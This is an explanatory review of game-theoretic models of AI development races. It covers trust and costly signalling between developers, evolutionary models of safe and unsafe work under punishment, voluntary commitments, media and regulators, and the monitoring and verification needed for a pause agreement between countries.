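Suppose the odds are 0.09, which means trust of 8.3 percent. With an average news lag of four years, rational firms can stop together. Once the news rate passes about 0.43 per year, an average lag of 2.3 years, each firm would rather wait for news, and the agreement collapses. Every equilibrium then ends in ruin until the rate reaches about 1.79 per year, an average lag of under seven months, when stopping first becomes worthwhile.

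Even after that, the danger falls slowly. With instant detection and odds of 0.09, the chance that two rational firms race forever can still be as high as 30 percent.

The harmful effect occurs only in a narrow range of trust, between about 7 and 12 percent in this example. Firms with less trust cannot agree to stop together at any speed of detection. As detection gets faster, firms with more trust become willing to stop first before the agreement on a common date collapses. The result is a weak reason to keep detection slow, but a stronger reason not to count on a modest improvement in monitoring when trust is very low.

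### Which signals could raise trust

In *Racing to Ruin*, trust is a fixed number that firms bring to the race. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can change it by reassuring each other, if trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. A state that takes a risk an untrustworthy state would refuse then reveals something about its intentions.

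Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give payoffs for a two-round version of this theory. A benign state has R = 2, T = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, as in an assurance game. A hostile state has T = 2 and R = 1 instead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. If two states met only once, a benign state would restrain itself only if its trust was at least 50 percent.

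Now suppose the two states play two rounds, with the payoffs of the first multiplied by k. If benign states show restraint in the first round and hostile states race, each state learns the other's kind, and two benign states cooperate in the second round. This pattern is an equilibrium if neither kind of state wants to imitate the other.

A hostile state that races in the first round has an expected payoff of 2kt, where t is trust. If it pretends to be benign, its expected payoff is t(k + 2) − (1 − t)k, because it can exploit a benign rival in the second round but a hostile rival may exploit it in the first. Pretending is no better than racing if k ≥ 2t.

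A benign state that shows restraint expects a payoff of t(2k + 2) − (1 − t)k. If it races, it expects tk and loses the chance to cooperate later. When trust, t, is below 50 percent, restraint is worthwhile if k ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

For the signal to work, the first-round stakes must therefore be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times the second-round stakes. If trust is 30 percent, that range is 0.6 to 1.5. Below it, hostile states would give up so little by sending the signal that they might send it too, and above it, the signal is too risky for benign states.

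Offensive realists, a group of international relations scholars, argue that signals nearly always carry too little risk to be convincing or too much to be worth sending, so states must assume the worst about each other. Kydd replies that suitable stakes exist at any level of trust above zero. The formulas support this, but the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow as trust falls. It runs from 0.2 to 0.25 at 10 percent trust, and from 0.04 to about 0.042 at 2 percent. A state that slightly misjudged its rival's trust would choose stakes outside the range. In a laboratory test, Yoder and Haynes found that signals worked in the direction the theory predicts, but participants cooperated less often than predicted, and low initial trust still reduced cooperation.

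By this logic, a developer could raise a rival's trust by visibly delaying a valuable model for a few months. A developer willing to reciprocate restraint would risk falling behind during the delay. One that hoped to exploit its rival would run the same risk and also give up a chance to pull ahead. A large donation to safety research would be a weaker signal if it cost both kinds of developer the same and both could expect to gain from it.

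Reassurance of this kind needs small steps, and *Racing to Ruin* does not allow them. Stopping there is permanent, so a firm can prove that it is willing to stop only by giving up the race for good. Temporary pauses would let a firm test its rival at lower stakes, but they would also be easier to fake, because a developer might pause for a month and still refuse to stop for good. Even with smaller steps, at 10 percent trust the early step must put at risk at least a fifth of what is at stake later, which would be an enormous amount to risk if the winner could dominate everyone else.

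### When signals mislead

Developers send many signals that were not designed to fit Kydd's conditions. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) examines how statements, test scores, audits and other visible conduct come to show that a developer's work benefits society. A signal's value as evidence depends on how closely it correlates with good behaviour in practice, whatever its wording.

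Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a developer is trustworthy, and 90 percent of trustworthy developers publish a set of ethical principles. If 80 percent of untrustworthy developers also publish one, publication should raise the rival's trust only to 11 percent. If only 10 percent of untrustworthy developers do, publication should raise it to 50 percent. Hassabis and Amodei said that they would prefer a mutual pause, but the statements were easy to make, so a rival could learn little from them about what either company would do.

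A true signal can still mislead. For example, a company may report a good result on one test and omit a bad result on a related one, so readers who assume it is sharing everything relevant will draw the wrong conclusion. Developers usually know more about their systems than the people who have to interpret their claims, and Rosenstock expects AI to widen this gap. Claims that pass through universities or governments can also seem neutral, even when a company's commercial interests shaped them.

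A signal can also mislead when nobody intends to deceive. The people who write a company's ethical principles may sincerely describe their own plans, but the document is a poor guide to the company's behaviour if the company's incentives favour acting differently.

Good signals can also lose their value. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a well-known story, colonial officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, so people began to breed them. A safety score could fail in the same way if regulators or rivals rewarded it, because developers would learn to raise the score without making their systems safer.

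Rosenstock recommends signals that are hard to fake. Some gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which a slow animal could not do. By contrast, harmless frogs can copy the bright colours of poisonous ones. A signal that is easy to fake can still be credible if sending it requires a sacrifice, as long as honest senders can bear it.

This also applies to repairing trust after a lapse. Rosenstock describes earlier work with Cailin O'Connor on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which players can apologise after defecting. Cooperation can evolve despite insincere apologies if apologising lowers a player's payoff or is hard to fake. The same players must also meet often enough, and some must be willing to accept an apology even though they risk being exploited again.

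## Reputation with customers, regulators and other developers

Customers can stop buying from a developer that cuts corners, regulators can fine it, and other developers can refuse to work with it. The computer scientist The Anh Han and various co-authors have modelled these responses with evolutionary game theory.

In evolutionary game theory, players tend to copy more successful players instead of working out their best move. Each player follows a fixed strategy, meets others at random, and occasionally compares its payoff with another player's. The higher the other player's payoff is relative to its own, the more likely it is to switch to that player's strategy. At one common setting, a player has a 73 percent chance of copying someone who earns 10 more and a 27 percent chance of copying someone who earns 10 less. Players also sometimes switch at random, so a strategy that has died out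 can return. The model's output is how common each strategy becomes in the long run.

### A race with a prize at the end

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model two developers that need W steps to reach supremacy in some field of AI. In each round, a developer works either safely, which costs c and completes one step, or unsafely, which costs nothing extra and completes s steps. The two share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. With b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5, the payoffs in one round are:

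| | B works safely | B works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **A works safely** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A works unsafely** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

Fernández Domingos and Han later used these payoffs, which form a deadlock, in their experiment with human players. The first developer to finish also wins a prize, B, which tied developers split. But a developer that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its earnings, and one that works unsafely half the time has a probability of p/2. The setback affects only the developer that took the risk.

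Suppose the race has 100 steps and the prize is 10,000. The next table gives the average payoff per round when each developer is always safe or always unsafe.

| Setback risk (p) | T | R | P | S | Game | Strategy that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 121.9 | 51 | 61.6 | 0.6 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 50% | 76.2 | 51 | 38.5 | 0.6 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 45.7 | 51 | 23.1 | 0.6 | Assurance game | Unsafe |
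| 90% | 15.2 | 51 | 7.7 | 0.6 | Assurance game | Safe |

When the prize is this large, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if p > 1 − 1/s, which is 33 percent here. Safe work spreads only if p > 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78 percent. Between these two values, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, unsafe work spreads although both developers would earn more by working safely.

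The second condition comes from comparing payoffs in a population where half the developers are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. In both cases it wins s times as fast, but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − p. Safe developers do better if 1/2 > (1 − p) × 3s/2, which rearranges to the condition above.

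In an assurance game, a model of copying predicts that safe work will usually spread if the trust threshold is below 50 percent, and unsafe work if it is above. The threshold is 81 percent at a risk of 70 percent, so unsafe work spreads, and 17 percent at a risk of 90 percent, so safe work does. Standard game theory allows both equilibria in these cases and doesn't predict which one a population will reach.

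More competitors widen the dilemma zone. With five developers it runs from 33 to 94 percent, because one unsafe developer is enough to take the prize from all the safe ones. In a short race, neither boundary moves if the setback also wipes out the safe rival's earnings, because a safe developer that has lost the race earns only 0.6 a round and so has very little to lose.

The lower boundary depends on how payoffs are counted. Han and colleagues average them per round, which rewards unsafe developers for finishing in two-thirds of the time. With payoffs added up over one whole race, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones at almost any risk. The "innovation zone" below 33 percent, where Han and colleagues advise against regulation, therefore relies on treating a faster finish as valuable in itself. It also leaves out harm to anyone but the developers.

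### Why reciprocity does so little in a short race

The third strategy, conditionally safe, is tit for tat, starting with safe work. Against an unsafe rival, a developer that follows it earns about 2 a round, compared with 0.6 for an always-safe developer. But the rival is half a step ahead after the first round. Both then move at the same speed, so the rival stays ahead and wins the whole prize, worth 150 a round. In the grim trigger condition, w, the chance of winning outright through one unsafe round, is 100 percent, so the threat to respond in kind does not deter unsafe work.

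Being caught by customers matters just as little. In one version of the model, customers may discover unsafe work and refuse the product. Even if they refuse it for the rest of a short race, the boundaries do not move, because the developer loses at most 2.4 a round and can still win the prize.

In a race of a million steps, the same prize is worth only 0.01 a round, so sales decide the outcome. Reciprocity and the chance of being found out then both strongly deter unsafe behaviour. If unsafe behaviour is never discovered, always-safe developers prevail over unsafe ones only when the risk of a setback is above 64 percent, but conditionally safe developers prevail once it is above 25 percent. Two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones when the risk is below 50 percent, so Han and colleagues conclude that regulators may need to encourage risk-taking in long races.

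That conclusion depends on a questionable detail of the payoff formulas, which include no setback risk for conditionally safe developers even when they respond to an unsafe rival by working unsafely in nearly every round. If these developers faced the same risk as the rival, their threshold would rise to 50 percent, and they would no longer spread at any risk level where unsafe work earned more.

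### Rewards and sanctions from other developers

Because reciprocity changes so little in a short race, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models safe developers that can slow an unsafe rival directly, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the press, or by refusing to share knowledge with it. The punisher sees what its rival did in the previous round, and loses some of its own speed when it punishes.

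Punishment can work even when it slows both developers by the same amount, because punishers still do well when they meet each other. If it lowers both speeds by 1.5, neither developer ever finishes, and punishers prevail over unsafe developers throughout the dilemma zone. If it lowers them by 1.125, the punisher makes no progress while the unsafe developer continues at a speed of 0.375, and punishers prevail at risks above about 56 percent.

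The gain may not last. Once everyone is safe, punishers never have to punish, so they earn the same as safe developers that never punish. Random copying can then replace punishers with non-punishers, after which unsafe developers can return. Punishment that does little harm to the punisher and severe harm to its target suppresses unsafe work more reliably, but it also does so when the risk is low, where the authors count the lost speed as over-regulation.

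A safe developer can instead reward a safe partner by speeding it up. If a reward adds 3 to the partner's speed and takes 1.5 off the giver's, two rewarding developers each move at 2.5 instead of 1, and they prevail over unsafe ones at risks above 44 percent. But rewarding developers remain rare, because a developer that accepts rewards and gives none does even better. They mainly help other safe developers spread. Han and colleagues find that punishment usually reduces unsafe work more than rewards do, while rewards avoid over-regulation. They recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is.

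### Networks and influential developers

In the models so far, every developer can meet and copy every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers on networks where each races against its neighbours and can copy only them. Developers observe how much their neighbours earn but do not punish them, and a safe developer influences others only by being successful.

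The results barely change on a grid where each developer has four or eight neighbours. On networks where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few, unsafe work becomes less common in the dilemma zone. The hubs tend to work safely in short races, and their neighbours copy them. When the researchers made the best-connected developers permanently safe, unsafe work fell sharply. In long races, one such developer among a thousand was often enough to make the whole population safe, even where unsafe work would have earned more.

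Most of this influence arises because the model adds up each developer's payoffs over all its races. A hub takes part in more races, so it can earn more in total and attract more imitators. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of connections, the results were almost the same as for the grid. The few companies at the frontier of AI also nearly all compete with one another, so they resemble the fully connected population more than a network with a few hubs. The model is therefore weak evidence that one respected company could lead the others to safety by example.

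### Promises with penalties for breach

A conditionally safe developer learns too late that its rival is unsafe. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, move some of that information to before the race. Two developers can first agree to work safely, at a small cost per round to each. The agreement holds only if both accept it, and developers that refuse face no penalty for unsafe work. There are five strategies:

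- promise, keep the promise and punish a partner that breaks it;
- promise and keep the promise, but never punish;
- promise and then work unsafely;
- refuse to promise and work unsafely;
- refuse to promise but work safely anyway.

Developers that keep their promises work unsafely when their rival refuses to make one. At a setback risk of 50 percent, a developer that openly refuses gets 38.5 a round from mutual racing, instead of the 76.2 it would get against a safe rival. Two developers that keep their promises get 51 each, minus the cost of the agreement. An open refusal warns the rival, so a developer can exploit a rival's restraint only by first making a false promise.

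Penalties deal with false promises. The partner sees the breach after one round and slows the cheat down, which also slows the partner somewhat. Suppose the cheat loses 1 unit of speed and the partner loses 0.3. In the 100-step race, the partner then finishes after about 142 rounds and the cheat would need 198, so the cheat loses the prize despite its early lead. If the partner also loses 1 unit, it stops, and some cheats survive in the population. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation as another penalty.

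When penalties are effective, the most common developers at low risk are those that openly refuse to promise safety. At intermediate risk, the most common are those that keep their promises and punish others for breaking theirs, and at high risk, those that are safe without promising. Voluntary agreements thus reduce unsafe work in much of the dilemma zone without suppressing it at low risk, and nobody has to know the risk in advance. The results are similar when an outside institution punishes breaches, but the model assumes that the institution detects every breach and omits the cost of monitoring and enforcement. The model also requires penalties large enough to make a leading developer lose the race, which is a much stronger sanction than embarrassment over a broken public pledge.

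### Customers who rely on the press

In the race models, developers divide a market of fixed value. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) also models the customers. A customer can adopt every AI product, reject every product, follow a free source that guesses whether a developer is safe, or pay for reports from the press, which investigates developers and identifies them as safe or unsafe with accuracy q. Customers who pay for the reports punish developers by refusing products reported as unsafe.

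Let x be the share of customers who follow the paid reports, b the revenue from one customer and c the extra cost of making a product safe. A safe developer sells to a share q of these customers and an unsafe one to 1 − q. All other customers treat the two alike. Safety therefore pays if

x(2q − 1)b > c.

With b = 0.4, c = 0.2 and reports that are 90 percent accurate, safety is worth its cost only if at least 62.5 percent of customers follow the reports. Halving the cost of safety halves that share. If the reports are 70 percent accurate, safety is not worth its cost even if every customer follows them.

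Customers will pay for reports only when they are unsure whether a product is safe. Suppose a safe product is worth 0.4 to a customer, an unsafe one is worth -0.8, and a report costs 0.05. Following the reports is then the best choice only if between 30 and 88 percent of developers are safe. Below that range, customers do better by rejecting every product, and above it, by adopting every product without checking.

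When reports make developers safe, customers therefore stop reading them, unsafe developers become more common, and the reports become valuable again. In one simulation that began with half the developers safe, this cycle continued indefinitely. When 45 percent were safe at the start, customers eventually rejected every product and all developers became unsafe. With a lower cost of safety and more expensive reports, 38.6 percent of about 1.2 million starting points led to the same collapse. Smaller simulated populations, whose members sometimes tried a new strategy at random, could recover from it.

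Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite a real case from May 2024, when Google's AI search feature suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. The story spread through social media and then the press, and Google changed the feature. Customers could see that fault and had a reason to care about it. The researchers acknowledge that their model covers only harm to a product's own users. A company could run a dangerous training experiment and still sell an excellent product, and customers who care only about the product would have no reason to leave.

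### Customers who check for themselves

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models customers who deal with the same developer repeatedly and pay for each check of its conduct. It defines trust as reduced monitoring, as Perret and colleagues do.

Reciprocity is powerful here because there is no final prize. Suppose a developer earns 4 a round from a customer, safety costs 1 a round, and the relationship can last ten rounds. A safe developer earns 3 a round, while an unsafe one earns 4 once and then loses a customer who checks, which averages 0.4 a round over the ten rounds.

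But when all developers are safe, customers who never check save the cost of checking and become more common. An unsafe developer facing these customers earns 4 a round minus any official penalty, so developers earn more by being safe only if the penalty is greater than 1. Bashir and colleagues find that AI becomes safe and widely used only if penalties exceed the cost of safety and checking costs little enough for customers to do it at least occasionally. In the other long-run outcomes, customers either use unsafe systems widely or reject AI altogether.

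### Who watches the regulator

Penalties work only if a regulator is willing to impose them. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models regulators as players with their own interests. A regulator receives funding of 4 whenever a customer adopts AI, and pays 0.5 to enforce the rules. In the basic version, it gets the funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it never enforces them, and even a very large fine deters nobody. Customers then adopt unsafe AI if it still benefits them and reject AI if it doesn't.

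Giving regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers can set off another cycle. Regulators enforce the rules and developers comply. Regulators then have nobody to catch and earn no bonus, so they stop enforcing the rules and unsafe work returns.

The better remedy in the model is to give the regulator a reputation. If customers adopt AI only when the regulator has a good record, it earns 3.5 by enforcing the rules (funding of 4 minus a cost of 0.5) and nothing by neglecting them. Enforcement, safe development and adoption can then all persist. But if enforcement costs 5, which is more than the funding, the regulator stops enforcing the rules unless it gets a large bonus. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible because testing advanced AI requires scarce experts and a lot of computing power. They also assume that customers learn the regulator's record accurately and for free.

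Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, drop that assumption by adding commentators, such as journalists, who can investigate or guess. A correct recommendation improves a commentator's reputation and a wrong one damages it. If guesses are wrong half the time and all customers follow the recommendations, investigating pays when

½ × (gain from being right + loss from being wrong) > cost of investigating.

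The gain and loss must add up to more than 1 if an investigation costs 0.5, and to more than 10 if it costs 5. When fewer customers listen, the commentator has less reputation at stake and less reason to investigate.

Commentators can investigate either developers or regulators. If they expose unsafe developers, developers can remain safe while regulators stop enforcing the rules. If they expose negligent regulators instead, honest reporting, enforcement, safe development and adoption can persist together. This requires investigating to be profitable, the regulator's funding to exceed the cost of enforcement, and the fine to exceed the cost of safety.

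### Imitation and chosen numbers

Copying reasonably describes how thousands of customers learn from experience which products to avoid, but it fits AI developers less well. The simulations typically contain about 100 developers that learn from many completed races, while only a few companies compete at the frontier, and they plan ahead. Developers also could not learn to avoid a disaster by copying others if nobody survived it.

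Foresight could make the results better or worse. At a setback risk of 70 percent, a population of developers that copy successful ones ends up unsafe, but two developers would choose safety if each were more than 81 percent sure that the other would too. A developer with foresight could also behave well until its customers stopped checking, and then exploit them.

The payoffs were chosen to explore the models, not estimated from the AI industry. The formulas are more informative than any percentage because they show which quantities matter. The most important quantity is the size of the final prize compared with the revenue earned along the way. Researchers who disagree about how soon a decisive AI system could arrive will also disagree about whether the short or the long race is the better guide.

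The more encouraging results about customers, regulators and the press come from models with no such prize for winning the race. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between AI companies. In these models, a developer loses all its income when customers leave, whereas a developer close to a decisive lead might accept a boycott in order to win.

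## Verification and the time left to respond to cheating

Regulators and customers respond to unsafe work from outside the race, but a rival can respond by going back to racing. That threat deters cheating only if the rival would find out early enough to change the outcome by responding, and would then rather race than keep holding back.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) takes a precedent from START, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. In 1989, US officials assessing how to verify it distinguished between collecting information (all that a perfect sensor does), judging how much a violation mattered, and taking countermeasures in time.

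### Detection in time

Let q be the chance that a cheat's rival detects the cheating within the response window, the time before the cheat's gain becomes decisive. A cheat that escapes detection gets T. One that its rival catches in time gets P, because the rival resumes racing. Cheating does not pay if

(1 − q)T + qP ≤ R, which rearranges to

q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right side is the same fraction that set the minimum discount factor under grim trigger. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, it is 1/2. Cheating discovered after the window has closed does not count towards q. For example, if a lead becomes decisive after six months, inspections that find every violation after eight months do not deter cheating.

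The formula also assumes that the cheated party will race once it learns of the cheating. It will if P > S, but in chicken, where S > P, it would rather stay behind. If the cheat foresees this, even fast detection will not deter it.

### Progress hidden until deployment

In the race with a rising safety threshold, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which each firm keeps a new system internal for a fixed lag. Until the firm deploys it, the system is invisible to the rival and creates neither profit nor risk.

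Suppose both firms are pacing and A starts to race in secret. B keeps pacing until A deploys its first faster system, one lag later, and then races too. By then A has a lead, which B never closes because both are at top speed. In the earlier example, if one unit of time is ten years, a lag of two years makes A's profit about 11 percent higher than in a level race until a disaster happens.

Whether that lead is worth the danger depends on the hazard. The next table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to this example with a constant hazard.

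| Hazard while above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% a year | 0.9 years |
| 7% a year | 2.0 years |
| 8% a year | 3.5 years |
| 9% a year | 6.1 years |
| 10% a year or more | Pacing survives any lag |

The speed of detection matters only between 5 and 10 percent. Below 5 percent, both firms prefer mutual racing to mutual pacing. At 10 percent or more, a firm that exceeded the threshold would lose more from the danger than it gained from growth, even if its rival never found out. The lags in the table are long partly because a lead in this model never forces the rival out of business.

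In this version, mutual racing is an equilibrium whatever the lag or hazard. If two firms are level and both racing, one that slows down loses profit without reducing the danger, because the danger depends on the firm in front.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress. They leave out any danger from the internal systems, which someone might steal before deployment.

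### What each side would pay for monitoring

Gan models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development while safety research continues. One country is six months ahead of the other. The payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6) make the game a prisoner's dilemma.

To get these numbers, Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the technology is worth another 4. A country that advances alone gets all 4, and otherwise the two countries split the 4 evenly. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause, and a country that advances alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

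Before the pause, the countries agree on a monitoring intensity, m. This is the rate of findings per month against a country that is cheating, much like the news rate in *Racing to Ruin*. If the response window is w months, a cheat escapes detection with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

P + (T − P)e^(−mw) ≤ R.

With Gan's payoffs, the chance of escape must be at most 1.5/2.2, or 68 percent. Taking logarithms gives

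m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w = 0.383/w.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months, so m must be at least 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average. At that rate, a cheat would succeed about two times in three. Cheating is still no better than complying, because success raises the cheat's payoff by only 0.7, while being caught lowers it by 1.5.

A government that wanted more assurance would need six times as much monitoring to cut the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent.

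Monitoring at intensity m costs each country 27m. A country accepts the agreement only if its payoff after this cost is at least what it would get from a race:

2.5 − 27m ≥ 1.0, or m ≤ 0.0556.

So neither country will pay for monitoring that yields more than 0.0556 findings a month, or one every 18 months. The agreement can work only if 0.383/w is at most 0.0556, which means the window w must be at least 6.89 months. With a shorter window, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth.

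### Why the window closes

The pause stops research on more capable systems, but companies keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more computing power, so it takes less time to reach the capability level at which the leader paused, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed.

| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Monitoring needed | Payoff from restraint after monitoring |
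|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The time left to respond to cheating falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for enough monitoring. If computing power doubled every three months, this point would come at month 10.9. By the same logic, an agreement that also limited the installation of new chips would delay it.

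Gan wants the test to apply to proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. The next table shows how the last workable month depends on the terms of the agreement and how similar the two countries are.

| Change to the example | Window at the start | Window needed | Last workable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
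| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.0 | 6.89 | 10.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never |
| Countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 6.89 | 12.4 |
| Countries are equal, and a 6-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | 6.89 | Never |

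Rivals with nearly equal computing power have less time to respond to cheating because the follower catches up faster. In the main example, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. That source dwindles as the gap narrows, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month lag. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, which does not slow down, and needs only 4.4 months.

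Cheaper monitoring matters most in that case. At half the cost, the countries need a window of only 3.45 months, so those that are nearly equal could at least begin a pause they would otherwise reject. In the main example, halving the cost extends the pause to month 31.8. The calculation no longer applies after that, because less than 4.2 months of the planned 36-month pause remain and the leader would restart before a cheating country could catch up.

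### Why mutual racing remains an equilibrium

Monitoring changes the payoffs from racing alone (T) and from restraint alone (S). If one country cheats and the other finds out in time to respond, both end up racing and get P. As detection becomes more likely, T and S move towards P. The next table leaves out the cost of monitoring, which is the same whatever the countries then do.

| Chance of timely detection | T | R | P | S | Trust needed for restraint |
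|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.20 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.60 | No level is enough |
| 32% | 2.50 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.32 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 57% |
| 60% | 1.88 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.84 | 21% |
| 90% | 1.22 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 3% |

Above 32 percent, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. The sensors in the opening one-shot example could not cause this change, because the firm that held back could not change course when its rival raced.

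As in any assurance game, racing is still an equilibrium. A country that expects its rival to race gets 1.0 by racing too, and less by waiting to see whether the rival does. Better monitoring lowers the trust needed but doesn't make it unnecessary, and the countries will pay only so much for monitoring. With a 12-month window, 0.0556 findings a month give a 49 percent chance of timely detection, and each country must then be about 36 percent sure that the other won't race. Faster detection can also do harm when trust is very low, as *Racing to Ruin* showed for agreements to stop on a common date.

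### Which inputs Gan assumes

Month 18.9 depends on the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and chose the monitoring cost of 27 as an illustration. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from an AI Futures Project scenario. Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public, and that the response window against a cheating leader stays at 12 months. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, the last workable month can fall from 18.9 to 12.4.

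Gan also assumes that the leader loses its position once the follower passes the frozen frontier. But in the same calculations, when a follower cheats from the first day and overtakes the leader, the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The short window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is itself valuable, for instance because a state could use it for a military or cyber operation.

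Whether a country would respond to cheating depends on the assumed risks. The scenario behind the other inputs assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start, which is much more dangerous than the payoffs imply. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout, as in a game of chicken, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement therefore works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

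Gan's finding that growing computing power reduces the time countries have to respond is more robust than the date. In every variation Gan tests in which the countries have any time to respond at the start, they have less two years later.

### When openness exposes a state

Gan counts monitoring only as an expense. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states object mainly to what monitoring reveals. In their theory, one state monitors another that might arm, and can respond with war, sabotage or weapons of its own. Greater openness makes secret arming easier to detect, but the monitoring state may also learn where to strike or how weak the other side is.

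An agreement must therefore be transparent enough to deter cheating, but not so revealing that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. With Gan's payoffs, deterring cheating requires at least a 32 percent chance of timely detection. Suppose inspections that detect cheating in time with probability q also make an attack worth 1 + 4q to the inspecting state. That state will keep the agreement, worth 2.5, as long as q is at most 37.5 percent, so the agreement can hold when q is between 32 and 37.5 percent. If inspections reveal more and an attack is worth 1 + 6q, the limit falls to 25 percent, and no level of openness meets both requirements.

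The inspecting state cannot commit to not using what it learns. The other state foresees this and refuses close inspection, even if it does not intend to cheat. As a result, the inspecting state cannot tell whether the other state is complying.

Coe and Vaynman prove that an agreement would always be possible if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, however tempting it was to cheat and however slow the response. With near-perfect monitoring, a state would learn almost immediately that its rival was arming. It would then be in the same military position as without an agreement, and both sides would have saved the cost of arming in the meantime.

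This seems to contradict Gan, for whom a short window ends cooperation. They disagree because Gan assumes that monitoring costs more the faster countries need to detect cheating, while Coe and Vaynman consider the cost of inspectors negligible compared with the cost of arming. If Coe and Vaynman are right, Gan's limit of 0.0556 findings a month is far too low, and the constraint is secrecy rather than cost.

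### Secrets inside a computing cluster

According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections have to be more intrusive when a weapon is small, quick to produce, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods. Inspections also reveal more when the same sites hold other secrets, especially military ones. A ban on producing nuclear material requires inspections at a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons could require them at many military bases.

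The same chips can train a prohibited system or answer customers' questions, so the presence of a computing cluster proves little. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this dilemma more generally: states want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. A cluster may also hold valuable models, training methods, customers' data and military work, and even a sensor outside the chips can leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, cite experiments in which researchers recovered the structure and learned parameters of neural networks from physical signals. A rival afraid of losing the race could also use a precise inventory of data centres to choose targets to attack.

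Other features make clusters easier to inspect than weapons factories. Companies own many of them, and the largest are visible from space, so an inspection may reveal little about their location that an attacker doesn't already know. The most sensitive secrets are data, and engineers may be able to prove something about the data without revealing it.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a verification device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would compute a hash of all traffic, a short code that changes if the data change. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the operator could check that nothing else got through. Later, the inspector could pick hashes at random and require the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would test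 the data without showing them to the inspector. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of exposing it.

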